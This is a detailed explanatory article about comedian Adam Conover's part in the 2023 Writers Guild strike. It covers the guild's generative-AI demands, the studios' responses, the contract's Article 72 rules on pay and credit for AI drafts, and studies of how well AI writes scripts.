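# Adam Conover and the fight over AI in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike

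## Adam Conover's place in the Writers Guild and the 2023 strike

Adam Conover is an American comedian and television writer, best known for *Adam Ruins Everything*, a truTV series about common misconceptions. He has sat on the board of the Writers Guild of America West since 2021, and in 2023 he was one of two dozen writers the guild appointed to negotiate with the Hollywood studios. The talks failed and the guild struck for 148 days. Throughout the strike, Conover argued the writers' case on picket lines, podcasts and television, and he became one of its most visible members. The contract that ended the strike contained the guild's first rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as scripts.

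### The guild, the studios and the contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two allied unions, West and East, which bargain together for film and television writers. They had about 11,500 members when the strike began, PBS reported. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents all the major studios and hundreds of production companies, including Netflix, Amazon, Apple, Disney and Sony. The two sides renegotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) every three years. It covers most of the work that guild writers do, according to the WGA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

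The MBA sets minimum pay, rules on credit, contributions to health and pension funds, and residuals, which are payments a writer receives when a company reuses the work. A writer with a good agent can get more, but a company that has signed the MBA can't offer less. Conover's show *Adam Ruins Everything* was not under the guild's contract in its first year. In the second, he persuaded the network to bring it under that contract. He told Woods in *Adam Conover*, a magazine interview from October 2023, that every writer on the show then earned far more and gained residuals and a pension.

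The 2023 bargaining round started in November 2022, when WGA West's *Press Room* (2022) listed the members of the negotiating committee. Talks opened the following March. In April the guild asked its members to authorize a strike, which would let its leaders call one if the contract expired without a deal. Members approved the authorization by 9,020 votes to 198, on a turnout of 79%, both records according to WGA's *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023).

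On May 1, the committee unanimously rejected the studios' last offer, and the governing bodies of the two unions unanimously voted to strike. The old contract expired at midnight, and the walkout began at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on May 2. In its letter announcing the strike, WGA (2023) complained that the studios would not guarantee any weeks of work in series television, wanted a "day rate" for comedy/variety writers, and were stonewalling on screenwriters' unpaid work and on AI.

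Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on September 24. The boards and the committee accepted it two days later, and Fortune (2023) reported that writers could resume work on scripts from 12:01 a.m. on September 27, before the membership had voted on the contract. According to WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023), members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90, the result was announced on October 9, and the term runs to May 1, 2026.

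### What a committee member does

The committee had 24 appointed writers, two of them co-chairs, plus six union officers who sat on it because of their posts. It did much of its work before the talks. The guild surveys every member before each round of talks, and almost 7,000 replied this time. Conover told Woods that he read every response from comedy/variety writers, the group he saw himself as representing. The committee used the surveys to make a long list of possible demands, cut that down to a plan, presented the plan at large member meetings and adjusted it after listening to the members who spoke.

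Conover said the bargaining involved a lot of waiting. The guild's team sat in a side room at the AMPTP's offices in Sherman Oaks, with a noise machine running so that nobody could overhear. About once a day a doorbell rang, and everyone went into a larger room to meet the companies' lawyers. Each side presented its proposals, then both withdrew to think. The writers attended so that the companies would see them, but they spoke only if the team had agreed on it beforehand. Conover likened the procedure to foreign policy. The lawyers had instructions from their bosses on how much they could give, and he saw the strike as a way to get past them to the chief executives, who could change those instructions.

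A member like Conover had a good deal of influence over what the guild asked for but rather less over the bargaining itself. Ellen Stutzman, the chief negotiator and a career member of the guild's staff, led the talks. Los Angeles Times' *WGA chief negotiator David Young replaced due to illness* (2023) reports that she took over from Young in the last days of February, just weeks before talks began. She had joined the guild as a research analyst in 2006 and risen to assistant executive director by 2018, according to Los Angeles Times' *Ellen Stutzman* (2024).

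The co-chairs, Chris Keyser and David Goodman, were both television writers and former presidents of WGA West. Keyser wrote the speech that first presented the agenda to members, which went through 22 drafts. John August, who also sat on the committee and hosts the screenwriting podcast Scriptnotes, introduced him on the show as the committee's "chief orator". Goodman was president during the guild's 2019 fight with the big talent agencies, when Conover has said he felt the most solidarity with other writers.

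Unlike an ordinary committee member, Conover also sat on the WGA West board, so he had a vote on both the committee's recommendation to strike and the strike itself.

### Comedy/variety writers and *The G Word*

Conover joined the WGA's negotiating committee for reasons other than AI. In the guild's *Meet the Negotiating Committee*, where members explained why they had joined, he said the committee needed writers who had worked in comedy/variety, the part of television that includes late-night shows, because of "serious issues" there. He also mentioned an interest in how worker organizing changes society. He did not mention AI in any of his answers. His first campaign for the board, in 2021, also led with comedy/variety, followed by streaming contracts and residuals.

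The grievance went back to a production meeting in 2020. Conover had just sold Netflix *The G Word*, a comedy series about the federal government. He was both a writer and an executive producer on it, which made him the other writers' boss. Jacobin's *Adam Pickets Everything* gives the fullest account. While the staff discussed how many writers to hire, a producer offered what he thought was good news: because the show was on Netflix, there was no minimum pay and no minimum term, and "we could hire and fire them by the day if we wanted". Other producers were delighted. Conover said his blood ran cold. He was asking writers to follow him from a small cable channel to the largest streaming service in the world, and they would lose protections they already had.

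The producer was right about the contract. Appendix A of the MBA gave comedy/variety writers on television a weekly minimum and guaranteed them 13 weeks' work at a time, but those terms did not extend to shows made for streaming. According to WGA (2023), the studios' May 1 offer would have paid weekly minimums on high-budget comedy/variety shows for streaming, but without the 13-week guarantee, and companies could still have employed writers by the day. The final deal included the guarantee for shows above a budget threshold ($600,000 for a weekly half-hour). It did not include the better streaming residuals that Conover wanted. In TheWrap's *Adam Conover Remembers When WGA Negotiations Kicked Into Gear*, he said on the day the strike ended that comedy/variety writers had "the worst residual in the entire book" and that he had been disappointed about it.

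This was a substantial win on the issue that had led him to join, though its practical value depends on how many shows meet the threshold. Conover acknowledged this limit, since streaming had not yet produced a hit late-night or game show.

### The public role

Conover explained the dispute in public before the strike began. WNYC's *Adam Conover Explains How Streaming Impacts TV Writers* (2023) aired on April 18, the day after the guild announced the authorization vote. Headgum's *Why Writers Are On Strike with David A. Goodman and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel* (2023), the May 17 episode of his own podcast, *Factually!*, featured two committee members. In late July he was the guest on Crooked Media's *The Strike to Keep Hollywood Human, with Adam Conover* (2023). Between these appearances, he filmed videos on the picket lines. He told Woods that a single video would get 10 million views across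 TikTok, Instagram and Twitter.

TheWrap described Conover as "an unofficial leader, or at least a public face on social media", and the second description seems more accurate. He did not run the negotiation, and others were making the case too. Keyser later told Written By, the guild's magazine, that the committee had "a lot of messengers" and that he and Goodman never felt they were carrying the message alone.

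Conover's best-known appearance was on CNN on the first day of the strike. The anchor Sara Sidner asked what he would say to executives who claimed that the industry was making less money. Conover replied that David Zaslav, the chief executive of CNN's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, had received $250 million the year before, "about the same level" as what 10,000 writers were asking for collectively. Sidner joked that Conover might have just ruined her career. Mediaite's *‘A Quarter of a Billion Dollars!’* has the exchange at length.

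The interview was good television, but Conover's numbers were loose. International Business Times pointed out that Zaslav's pay for 2022, the year before the interview, was $39.3 million. The $246.6 million package was for 2021, and $203 million of it was a one-time grant of stock options. The comparison with the writers doesn't quite work either. The guild valued its proposals at $429 million a year across all the companies, far more than even Zaslav's 2021 package, and Warner Bros. Discovery would have paid only a share of that. Conover also said that writers' pay had fallen 23% in ten years. The guild's statistic covered only writer-producers, a senior grade in television, whose median pay had dropped 4%, or 23% after inflation. These problems don't support the studios' claim that they were short of money, but they are a reason to check Conover's figures before repeating them.

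It is not always clear whether Conover was speaking for the guild or for himself. The May 1 strike letter, signed with the names of the whole committee, including his, stated the guild's position. His interviews are harder to sort because he tended to say "we" and hosts introduced him as a guild negotiator. He sometimes made the distinction himself. On *The Town*, a podcast from The Ringer, he predicted on May 2 that advertisers would force Netflix to make its viewing data public, then added, "That's me speculating. I'm not speaking for the Writers Guild right there." He gave no such disclaimer in the same conversation when he expressed a low opinion of AI's ability to write scripts. It is probably safest to treat his accounts of the guild's proposals as the guild's position and his forecasts about technology and business as his own. The Memorandum of Agreement, which contains the full negotiated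 text, is the authority on what the contract requires.

### Was the deal worth three times the offer?

In the TheWrap interview, Conover said the guild had won a deal three times as big as the studios' May 1 offer. The guild's own estimates, in the summary it issued on September 25, can be used to check his claim.

| | Estimated value per year |
| --- | --- |
| Guild's proposals, May 1 | $429 million |
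| Studios' offer, May 1 | $86 million |
| Tentative agreement, September 25 | $233 million |

The deal was therefore worth about 2.7 times the offer. Conover was rounding up slightly, since three times the offer would have been $258 million. The deal looks less triumphant when compared with the guild's demand. The guild got 54% of what it had asked for, and the studios moved 43% of the distance between their offer and that demand.

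The estimates are all the guild's, including the value of the studios' offer, and the summary does not explain how the guild calculated them. The columns may not be strictly comparable, because the final deal includes a higher health-fund contribution that the guild proposed only after the strike had started. Conover also claimed that the deal was three times the size of the previous contract, but the summary gives no figure to support this.

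A dollar total is also a poor measure of the terms that mattered most to many writers. The studios had refused even to make a counteroffer on minimum staffing for writers' rooms, the groups that write a series together. The guild had asked for at least eight writers for a ten-episode season and got five, with an exception for a series that one person writes alone. Whether that counts as 63% of a demand or as a new principle depends on later contracts. Conover saw the staffing minimum and most of the deal as new principles, which he expected the guild to build on in negotiations every three years.

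### After the strike

Conover still holds office in the guild, whose members re-elected him to the WGA West board for two years in September 2025. He finished fifth of 17 candidates for eight seats, with 1,586 votes from 2,567 ballots, or roughly 62% of voters, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2025 Officers and Board of Directors* (2025).

He was not, however, on the negotiating committee that WGA (2025) announced that November for the next round of talks. His absence was not unusual. Only seven of the 24 writers appointed for 2023 returned as appointed members, including August and Sanchez-Witzel as the new co-chairs, and Keyser and Goodman were also absent. Stutzman stayed on as chief negotiator. When members ratified the next contract in April 2026, Conover was on the board but was no longer one of the guild's appointed negotiators.

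## How the guild's AI proposal became a central issue in the strike

AI was close to the bottom of the guild's list when talks opened in March 2023. August, who had pushed to include it, recalled on Scriptnotes that it was "just a tiny little footnote at the end". Six months later, Conover said that members would have refused to ratify a contract without strong terms on AI. The studios were a major cause of that change, but not the only one.

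### The three demands and the reply

On May 1, the day the talks collapsed, WGA published a two-page chart of its proposals and the studios' answers. It wanted three rules on AI for all projects under the MBA:

- AI could not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers, such as treatments, scripts and rewrites.
- Companies could not use AI output as "source material", meaning earlier material behind a script, such as a novel, which can affect the writer's credit.
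- Companies could not train AI on material that writers had produced under the contract. Training adjusts a model on existing text so that it can produce similar text.

In *My history with AI*, August (2023) gave the name "Nora Ephron Problem" to the worry behind the third demand, that someone could feed Ephron's screenplays into an AI system and generate a "new" script in her voice.

The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. August wrote that they had "refused to make a counter", although the guild's own chart lists the meetings as a counteroffer. But the meetings would not have bound the studios to anything, and dot.LA reported that guild members took the offer particularly badly.

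The studios explained their position on May 4 in AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They said AI raised hard creative and legal questions, and that writers wanted to use it without changing how credits work. They said this was complicated because nobody can copyright AI material, so the subject needed "a lot more discussion". They added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit.

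Michael Winship, the president of WGA East, told Fortune (2023) that the guild was "not totally against AI" and that the technology could be useful. Some of the strike's supporters thought the guild was asking for too much on AI. Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) called the strike "righteous" but rejected its AI demands.

The definition of a writer, however, did not address the guild's main worry. August told the US Copyright Office on May 17 that the proposal was broadly meant to stop employers from using AI to devalue writers' work. He listed lower pay first, then loss of credit and, in the most extreme case, employers no longer hiring writers.

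### From a bad draft to a lower fee

The MBA sets higher minimum pay for writing a screenplay than for rewriting one. Which minimum applies depends on whether the company gives the writer existing material to work from, called "assigned material" in the contract. In early 2023 the contract had no rule on whether an AI draft counted as assigned material.

Suppose a company gets a screenplay from a chatbot for almost nothing, hands it to a writer and calls the job a rewrite. The writer finds the draft useless, throws it away and writes a new script, but the company pays only for a rewrite.

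The company saves the difference between the two fees, minus what it spent on the draft, whether or not the draft is any good. A useless draft is worse for the writer than a decent one, because the writer does all the work of a new script for the lower fee. The draft could also reduce the writer's credit or deprive the writer of "separated rights", which are rights in an original work that its writer keeps even though the company owns the script.

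The old contract may have allowed this, despite the studios' argument that AI could not be a "writer." In August, the studios complained that the guild was getting more protection against AI drafts than writers had when a studio gave them a script by a British writer working outside the MBA. The comparison implies that a draft could already reduce a writer's fee even when the guild's contract did not cover its author.

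The guild has since met with every major studio about AI, and Written By reported in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of the studios assigning AI-generated material to writers. But by then the new contract had removed the saving, so this is weak evidence of what the studios would have done without the contract.

### Where the proposal came from

August had watched a demonstration of Sudowrite, an AI tool for fiction writers, in the summer of 2021, and his small software company made a small investment in it. In June 2022 a data scientist, Stephen Follows, showed him screenplay scenes that Follows and a friend were generating with an early OpenAI model. August thought the scenes were bad, "not even first year of film school", but he was alarmed that the pair were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract. By early July he was asking guild staff how the existing rules would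 treat such a script.

WGA West then set up a board committee, which studied the issue and recommended the proposal. John Rogers, a WGA West board member, was probably describing this committee when he said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that he was one of several writers who had been studying AI since 2022. When the idea reached the negotiating committee in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, some members wondered if it was too early.

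AI was not on the guild's original list of demands, according to a June 2023 festival panel covered in /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*. Greg Iwinski, a late-night comedy writer who sat on the committee for WGA East, said on the panel that the committee raised the issue because members at each meeting kept telling them to.

Neither August nor Rogers credits Conover with helping to draft the proposal. His contribution was to explain to the public what it was and why it had become so important.

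### The "red alert"

Conover gave the first version of his account on May 2, in the interview The Ringer published. He said the guild had been "a bit worried" about a new technology and wanted protection as a precaution. He had expected the studios to agree easily, partly because it wasn't clear that anyone could copyright AI material. He thought they would at least say they weren't going to do this anyway. Instead, they "rejected it so hard and refused to even discuss it". He called that "a red alert for writers" and said the studios themselves had made the issue more important.

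By late September, Conover was describing the studios' refusal to bargain over AI as a source of bargaining power for the guild. He told TheWrap that the companies had "inflamed our membership", so the guild could warn them that members would reject a deal with weak AI terms. Members, he said, were "obsessed with this topic and will not accept less than total protection". He thought AI would never have become such a powerful issue if the studios had bargained over it in the spring.

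Other negotiators gave similar accounts. August and Iwinski both reported that the studios said during negotiations that they did not want to limit their use of a technology that might benefit them later. Iwinski compared this to finding a man with a can of gasoline who explains that he might need it. Keyser said of AI on Scriptnotes that the companies "made us afraid of it in ways that we hadn't been before". He called AI "a gift in some ways" for the guild and said the companies' handling of it was a huge mistake.

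These sources are all from the guild, which looks better in a story where the studios blundered. Still, the reason they report fits the studios' behavior better than the one the studios gave publicly. If the studios had merely found the questions hard, they could have offered temporary limits, or limits on pay and credit alone, as they did in August.

Conover's claim that the studios "refused to even discuss it" is too strong. They offered annual discussions of AI but refused to bargain over limits in this contract. That refusal wasn't the only cause of the members' anger. If Iwinski is right, members were pressing the issue before the studios had said anything. August also mentioned the arrival of GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, which convinced him that the guild could not wait another three years. Then the Directors Guild of America, which bargains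 separately, reached a deal with the studios around the start of June. August thought the deal's AI language was "really insufficient" and said it had riled up the writers further.

Keyser also thought the issue caught on because it fitted the guild's existing complaint that companies wanted fewer writers to do more work. AI made a long list of separate demands begin to sound like a single argument. It also connected the writers with workers elsewhere who feared that a machine could replace them.

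Members did accept less than "total protection". The final contract left the question of training unresolved, and 99% of those who voted approved it. Conover was reporting what the guild had told the studios, which was probably a negotiating position. Members might well have rejected a contract with no AI rules, but they never had to vote on one.

### The August offers

The studios made their first real offer on AI on August 11, after 102 days of strike. AMPTP (2023) published the details on August 22. The offer used the term generative AI (GAI), and had these main points:

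- GAI is not a writer, so its output is not literary material.
- An AI draft would not count as assigned material. A writer whom a company asked to rewrite an AI screenplay would get the full fee for a screenplay.
- An AI draft would not count as source material when the guild worked out credits, and it would not cost the writer separated rights.
- A company that gave a writer AI material would have to disclose it.
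- Companies could not require writers to use GAI.

The guild first demanded a flat ban on AI writing. Under the studios' offer, a company could still generate a script with AI, but it could not pay a lower fee to the writer it hired to fix it. The studios offered nothing on AI training.

Conover told TheWrap that the mid-August package was "a sop to our requests without actually providing any protections whatsoever". That may be fair for some parts of the package, but it is wrong about AI, where the studios had conceded most of what the guild wanted on pay and credit. The guild was more generous at the time. In WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the committee told members that there had been "real discussions" and movement on AI, but not enough, and the only gap it named was AI training.

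In between, according to a timeline in an undated statement from AMPTP (2023), the guild gave details of a revised AI proposal on August 16 and the studios answered with a revised offer the next day. The studios said the two sides were "close" on AI and that the guild had not replied when asked to identify any remaining holes. Both sides could be right, since they were close on pay and credit but far apart on training.

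Serious bargaining on the whole contract resumed on September 20, and the two sides finished in four or five days. Conover remembered that the lawyers' longest argument over AI was about training, and that it continued after everyone else wanted to be done. The strike probably won the AI rules on pay and credit, but the studios had offered most of them more than a month before it ended.

The studios' delay hurt their own position. August said the guild's first proposals contained nothing on disclosure, which the final contract requires. Rogers told LAist that this rule was meant to protect pay, because a writer who doesn't know a draft came from AI can't insist on the full fee. Keyser also thought the extra months had made the guild's AI proposals much more sophisticated.

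### Was AI "completely incapable"?

In the May 2 interview, Conover also said that AI was "completely incapable of doing anything of help to produce production-ready scripts" and called it "ludicrous" to think otherwise. Some people in the industry disagreed. That same week, the producer Todd Lieberman predicted that AI would write a film within three years, and "a good one", according to Inquirer's *Hollywood scribes up in arms over tapping AI as writers*.

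Conover claimed both that AI could not produce a finished script and that it was no help in producing one. The first claim was safe in May 2023, but the second was bolder and has held up badly.

In the largest test, which was on prose, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading master of fine arts (MFA) programs for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

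The table gives the odds ratios for writing quality. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they favored the AI passage.

| Readers | AI with instructions and samples only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFA-trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The expert readers preferred human writing by almost eight to one when the AI had only a prompt. After the AI was fine-tuned, they chose its passage an estimated 58% of the time, according to a statistical model fitted to their choices. General readers preferred the AI's writing in both rounds. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would charge $25,000 for that much writing, though the AI text would still need a lot of editing. This is fairly close to August's Nora Ephron Problem, with novelists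 in place of a screenwriter.

Writing a script is a different job, and two smaller studies tested it directly. In *Beyond Direct Generation*, Lei, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 professional Chinese television writers to score scenes blind on a 12-point scale. Human scenes averaged 9.75. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, got 8.06 with their own system, which first writes a scene as prose and then converts it into a script. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 6.95. Only scores of 11 and 12 counted as "directly usable", so even the human scenes fell short of Conover's "production-ready" on average. Lei and colleagues concluded that their system's scripts could serve as "viable first drafts" for professional writers to refine, which is the arrangement the guild had feared, although the drafts are no longer useless.

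In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short dramas, which are melodramas in very brief episodes for phones. The model rewrote professional scripts from outlines, compared the results with the originals and compiled writing rules from its mistakes. Five readers then compared 15 of its new episodes with human ones, choosing the human version 47 times and the AI version 21 times, with 7 ties. But the only professional screenwriter among them preferred the AI version in 9 of 15 pairs, mostly for its tighter plots and stronger endings. Readers who preferred the human scripts complained most often that the AI's dialogue didn't sound like real speech.

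This is thin evidence on scripts. Two of Li's five readers had co-written the paper, and the readers often disagreed with each other. In all three studies the AI also worked from a description of what should happen, so it didn't have to invent a story, let alone sustain one for two hours. But stronger models have come out since, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do now. "Completely incapable of doing anything of help" is no longer a reasonable description. These studies don't show whether AI can write a whole film or series that a studio would shoot without a rewrite.

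Conover was just as critical of AI by the end of the strike. In September 2023 he compared it to crypto, as a technology "powered by hype and speculation". In June 2026 he published a video titled "Welp, everyone HATES A.I.", though people could dislike AI whether or not it can write.

The case for limits did not depend on his being right, because a studio could use even a useless AI draft to justify a lower fee. Iwinski made a similar point about jobs, saying the danger was "that our bosses don't care", not that AI would match writers' quality. Better AI does change the argument. Paying a writer only for a rewrite is plainly unfair when the draft is worthless, but rewriting a good draft may really be less work. The case for the full fee then has to rest more on protecting writers' livelihoods than on paying them for the work they did.

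Conover's low opinion of AI was most useful to the guild for interpreting the studios' motives. If the technology couldn't help anyone make a script, the studios would lose nothing by agreeing not to use it, so their refusal looked sinister. But refusing was ordinary business caution if they expected AI to improve, and with every improvement since, they would give up more by accepting such limits.

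## What the contract says about using AI to write scripts

The guild's AI rules are in Article 72 of the MBA, and the official text is in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2023 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2023). Most of the article covers what happens when a writer receives AI-generated text, and it does not resolve the dispute over AI training. According to the Writers Guild of America (2026), the 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 protections, so they now run until May 1, 2030.

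Article 72's definition of GAI covers programs such as ChatGPT, which learn patterns from data. It excludes "traditional AI", such as software used to make visual effects.

### AI is not a writer

The companies agreed that AI is not a person, so it can't be a "writer" under the contract and nothing it writes is literary material. The rule covers text from both traditional and generative AI, whether or not a company shows it to a writer. Rogers gave another reason for the rule, telling LAist that AI output "is not creative work".

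The rule means a writer never has to share a credit with a chatbot. The studios gave up little, since they had said in May 2023 that the contract already defined a writer as a person. The rule also doesn't require a company to hire a person to write a script.

### What a studio owes for "rewriting" an AI script

The rule on pay and credit applies when a company gives a writer AI text that nobody has published or exploited, and tells the writer to base a script on it. As in the studios' August offer, the company must disclose that AI produced the text. The text doesn't count as assigned material or source material, and the writer can't lose separated rights because of it.

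Article 72 includes an example in which a company asks "Writer A" to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay. The table prices that example using the minimum pay rates for May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2027, from AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026).

| Minimum fee | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Screenplay without a treatment | $103,822 | $50,448 |
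| Extra payment when there is no assigned material | $23,077 | $11,542 |
| Total due to Writer A (screenplay plus extra payment) | $126,899 | $61,990 |

On the more expensive film, the writer gets 2.75 times the rewrite fee, a difference of $80,747. The company owes the same minimum fee whether it gives the writer an AI draft or no draft at all.

The company may also owe Writer A another $46,152 for a rewrite. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), a company that pays 225% of the minimum or less for a first draft must also hire that writer for a rewrite. Article 72 doesn't mention this guarantee. But under the guild's guidance, in Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence*, Writer A would be "the first writer of the screenplay", in which case the guarantee probably applies.

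The 2026 contract also created a minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", a job in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. The minimum applies only if the writer's contract uses that term. A writer may therefore be due $57,500 for replacing a colleague's script but $126,899 for much the same work on a chatbot's. The company would normally have paid the colleague already, so the difference makes more sense as a way to ensure that some human gets the full fee for every script than as a measure of labor.

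If the company hires a Writer B to revise Writer A's script, Writer B is due at least the rewrite fee, and the guild must consider Writer A's script when it decides the credits. Writer A isn't guaranteed a credit, but competes for it as the first writer rather than as someone who revised an existing draft. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that this status also affects residuals. Credited film writers share 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from television, streaming and online rental. On $10 million of receipts, that would be $120,000, nearly as much as the minimum fee.

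In a second example in Article 72, a television company gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay (a television script). The company must pay the writer for both the story and the teleplay. For an hour of network prime time, that is currently $47,460, instead of $31,225 for the teleplay alone.

All these figures are minimums, so Article 72 wouldn't raise the fee of a writer whose agent has negotiated $300,000 for a rewrite. The pay rule matters most to writers paid at or near the minimum.

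### The exception for published material

The pay and credit rule does not cover AI text that somebody has already published or exploited. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article on a Harvard law journal site, called this a possible flaw within weeks of the deal.

If a stranger generates a novel with AI and sells it online, and a studio buys the film rights, this part of Article 72 does not protect the writer who adapts it. The minimum for the screenplay drops from $126,899 to $103,822 if the studio treats the novel as assigned material. The novel could also count as source material for the credits, as a human's novel would.

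The companies promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". A studio therefore can't publish a chatbot's screenplay online just so it can offer a writer only the rewrite fee. But the guild would have to show that the studio published the script for that purpose, and the promise doesn't cover text published by anyone else. Article 72 also doesn't define "exploited".

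This gap probably mattered little in 2023, when few studios would have wanted to adapt an AI novel. It matters more now that general readers in a blind test have preferred AI prose to prose by trained writers, although the test used only short passages.

### When the writer wants to use AI, or doesn't

A writer may use generative AI only with the company's consent and must follow the company's AI policies. Notifying the studio, which Fortune (2023) reported as the requirement, isn't enough. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright.

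NBCUniversal's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) is an example of such a policy, though it covers productions in Canada and isn't specific to writers. Staff need the studio's written approval before they use a generative AI tool. Anyone who has used one, or plans to, must immediately tell the line producer or a studio lawyer.

If the company consents to a writer's use of AI, the contract treats the finished script as the writer's own literary material, even if it includes AI text. The writer keeps the full fee and remains eligible for credit. Article 72 sets no minimum for how much of the script the human must write. It also doesn't specify what happens to the pay and credit of a writer who uses AI secretly, but these protections depend on consent, so secret use is risky.

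A company can't require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program such as ChatGPT to write literary material. It can require programs that don't generate written material, such as plagiarism detectors. It might also be able to require a chatbot that only summarizes research, since the ban covers only text that would be literary material if a person had written it.

This wording may not protect writers who refuse to use AI from indirect pressure. A producer could say that AI is optional and then give the next job to whoever turned in pages fastest. Conover warned of similar pressure over the contract's new staffing minimums. He told TheWrap that showrunners, the writers in charge of a series, should not be able to waive the minimums, because companies would demand the waiver before picking up a show.

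### Disclosure and meetings

The duty to disclose AI material is part of the pay and credit rule, so it applies only to unpublished AI text that the company tells a writer to use as the basis for a script. The Writers Guild of America reads the duty more broadly. Its guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, includes AI-generated notes among the things an employer must disclose.

The guild's reading is sensible, but a company could dispute it. An executive who uses a chatbot to write notes on a script is arguably telling the writer how to change existing work, not supplying a basis for new work. An arbitrator might have to settle the point. A company also can't disclose AI use it doesn't know about, and it may not know if a producer used a chatbot privately.

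Each company must also meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses and plans to use GAI. In May 2023 the studios had offered one meeting a year and nothing else. The guild can't veto a company's plans at these meetings, and confidentiality agreements may prevent it from telling members what it learns. But it keeps its right under federal labor law to demand information it needs to enforce Article 72.

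### Does the contract stop studios from using AI to write scripts?

Conover told TheWrap that the deal's AI terms "specifically prevent companies from using AI to write scripts" and also stop them from using it to revise scripts or weaken writers' credits. He was right about credits, apart from the exception for published material, but wrong about writing and revising. Nothing in Article 72 forbids a company to generate a script with AI, and the rule on pay would have no purpose if this were forbidden.

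The Writers Guild of America had used similar language in its *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023), which said that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". This is true in a narrow sense, because the contract defines literary material so that AI text never qualifies. Anyone who didn't know the term would take the sentence for a ban. The Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported that the guild had "convinced Hollywood not to use" generative AI to produce or modify scripts. The guild did warn in its summary that the Memorandum prevails wherever the two differ, and WGA West's current guidance replaces the line with wording much closer to the contract.

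Conover was more careful elsewhere in the interview. He said companies would have to disclose their use of AI "when the companies do use artificial intelligence", which implies that they may use it. He also admitted the contract couldn't cover every use.

Article 72 doesn't prevent a studio from generating a film script with AI and shooting it without hiring a writer. The studio would have other reasons to hesitate, especially the weak copyright protection for AI text, which studios themselves had complained about. The new staffing minimums provide an additional safeguard for series but not for films.

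For now, the fee is the main deterrent. Most AI scripts would need work, and a studio that hires a guild writer to do it owes the full first-writer fee. This works well while AI drafts are poor, but a studio with a draft good enough to shoot doesn't have to hire a writer or pay the fee. The rule even gives studios a small incentive to accept an imperfect script, since hiring a writer to fix it would cost at least $126,899 on a bigger film.

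### How outsiders judged the rules

Early reviews of the contract were mostly favorable. Coyle (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that the writers had won "significant guardrails". Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* called the outcome a "remarkable victory". In *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, the Authors Guild, which represents book writers, welcomed the ban on forcing writers to use AI. The law firm McGuireWoods was more cautious, calling the Writers Guild "tentatively successful" in getting its AI demands.

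In *A Pyrrhic Victory?*, Grindley argues that the deal's AI provisions are meant to curtail AI but rest on the implicit assumption that companies will use it. That is a fair description of Article 72. It is less clear that this makes the victory Pyrrhic, because without the rule companies could have used AI drafts to argue for lower fees.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from LRI Online, a consultancy that works for employers, argued that the contract's AI language protects studios as much as writers and wasn't necessarily a union win. The first claim has some merit, since the company decides whether a writer may use AI at all. The second is hard to reconcile with the fact that the studios offered most of these terms only after more than 100 days of strike.

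### The contrast with the directors' contract

Conover thought the Writers Guild's rules were better than the deal the Directors Guild of America had reached in June 2023. He called a blanket promise that AI could not replace a director "loosey goosey language" and said the writers' terms were specific.

The directors' AI terms take up about a page of the Directors Guild of America's *2023 DGA BA FLTTA Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). Companies must assign the customary duties of directors and their teams to a person covered by the contract, and they acknowledge that generative AI isn't a person. They must consult the director or other employee before using generative AI in connection with creative elements. TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported that some directors objected to the phrase "without consultation" because consultation is weaker than consent.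 The terms include no special fee, no duty to disclose AI material and no ban on requiring a director to use AI. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* called them "simpler and less protective" than the writers' rules.

Conover was right about the level of detail, but the directors' clause he mocked has stronger wording on replacement than the writers' contract does. A studio that let AI direct a film would break an explicit promise to give the job to a person, whereas Article 72 contains no such promise about writing.

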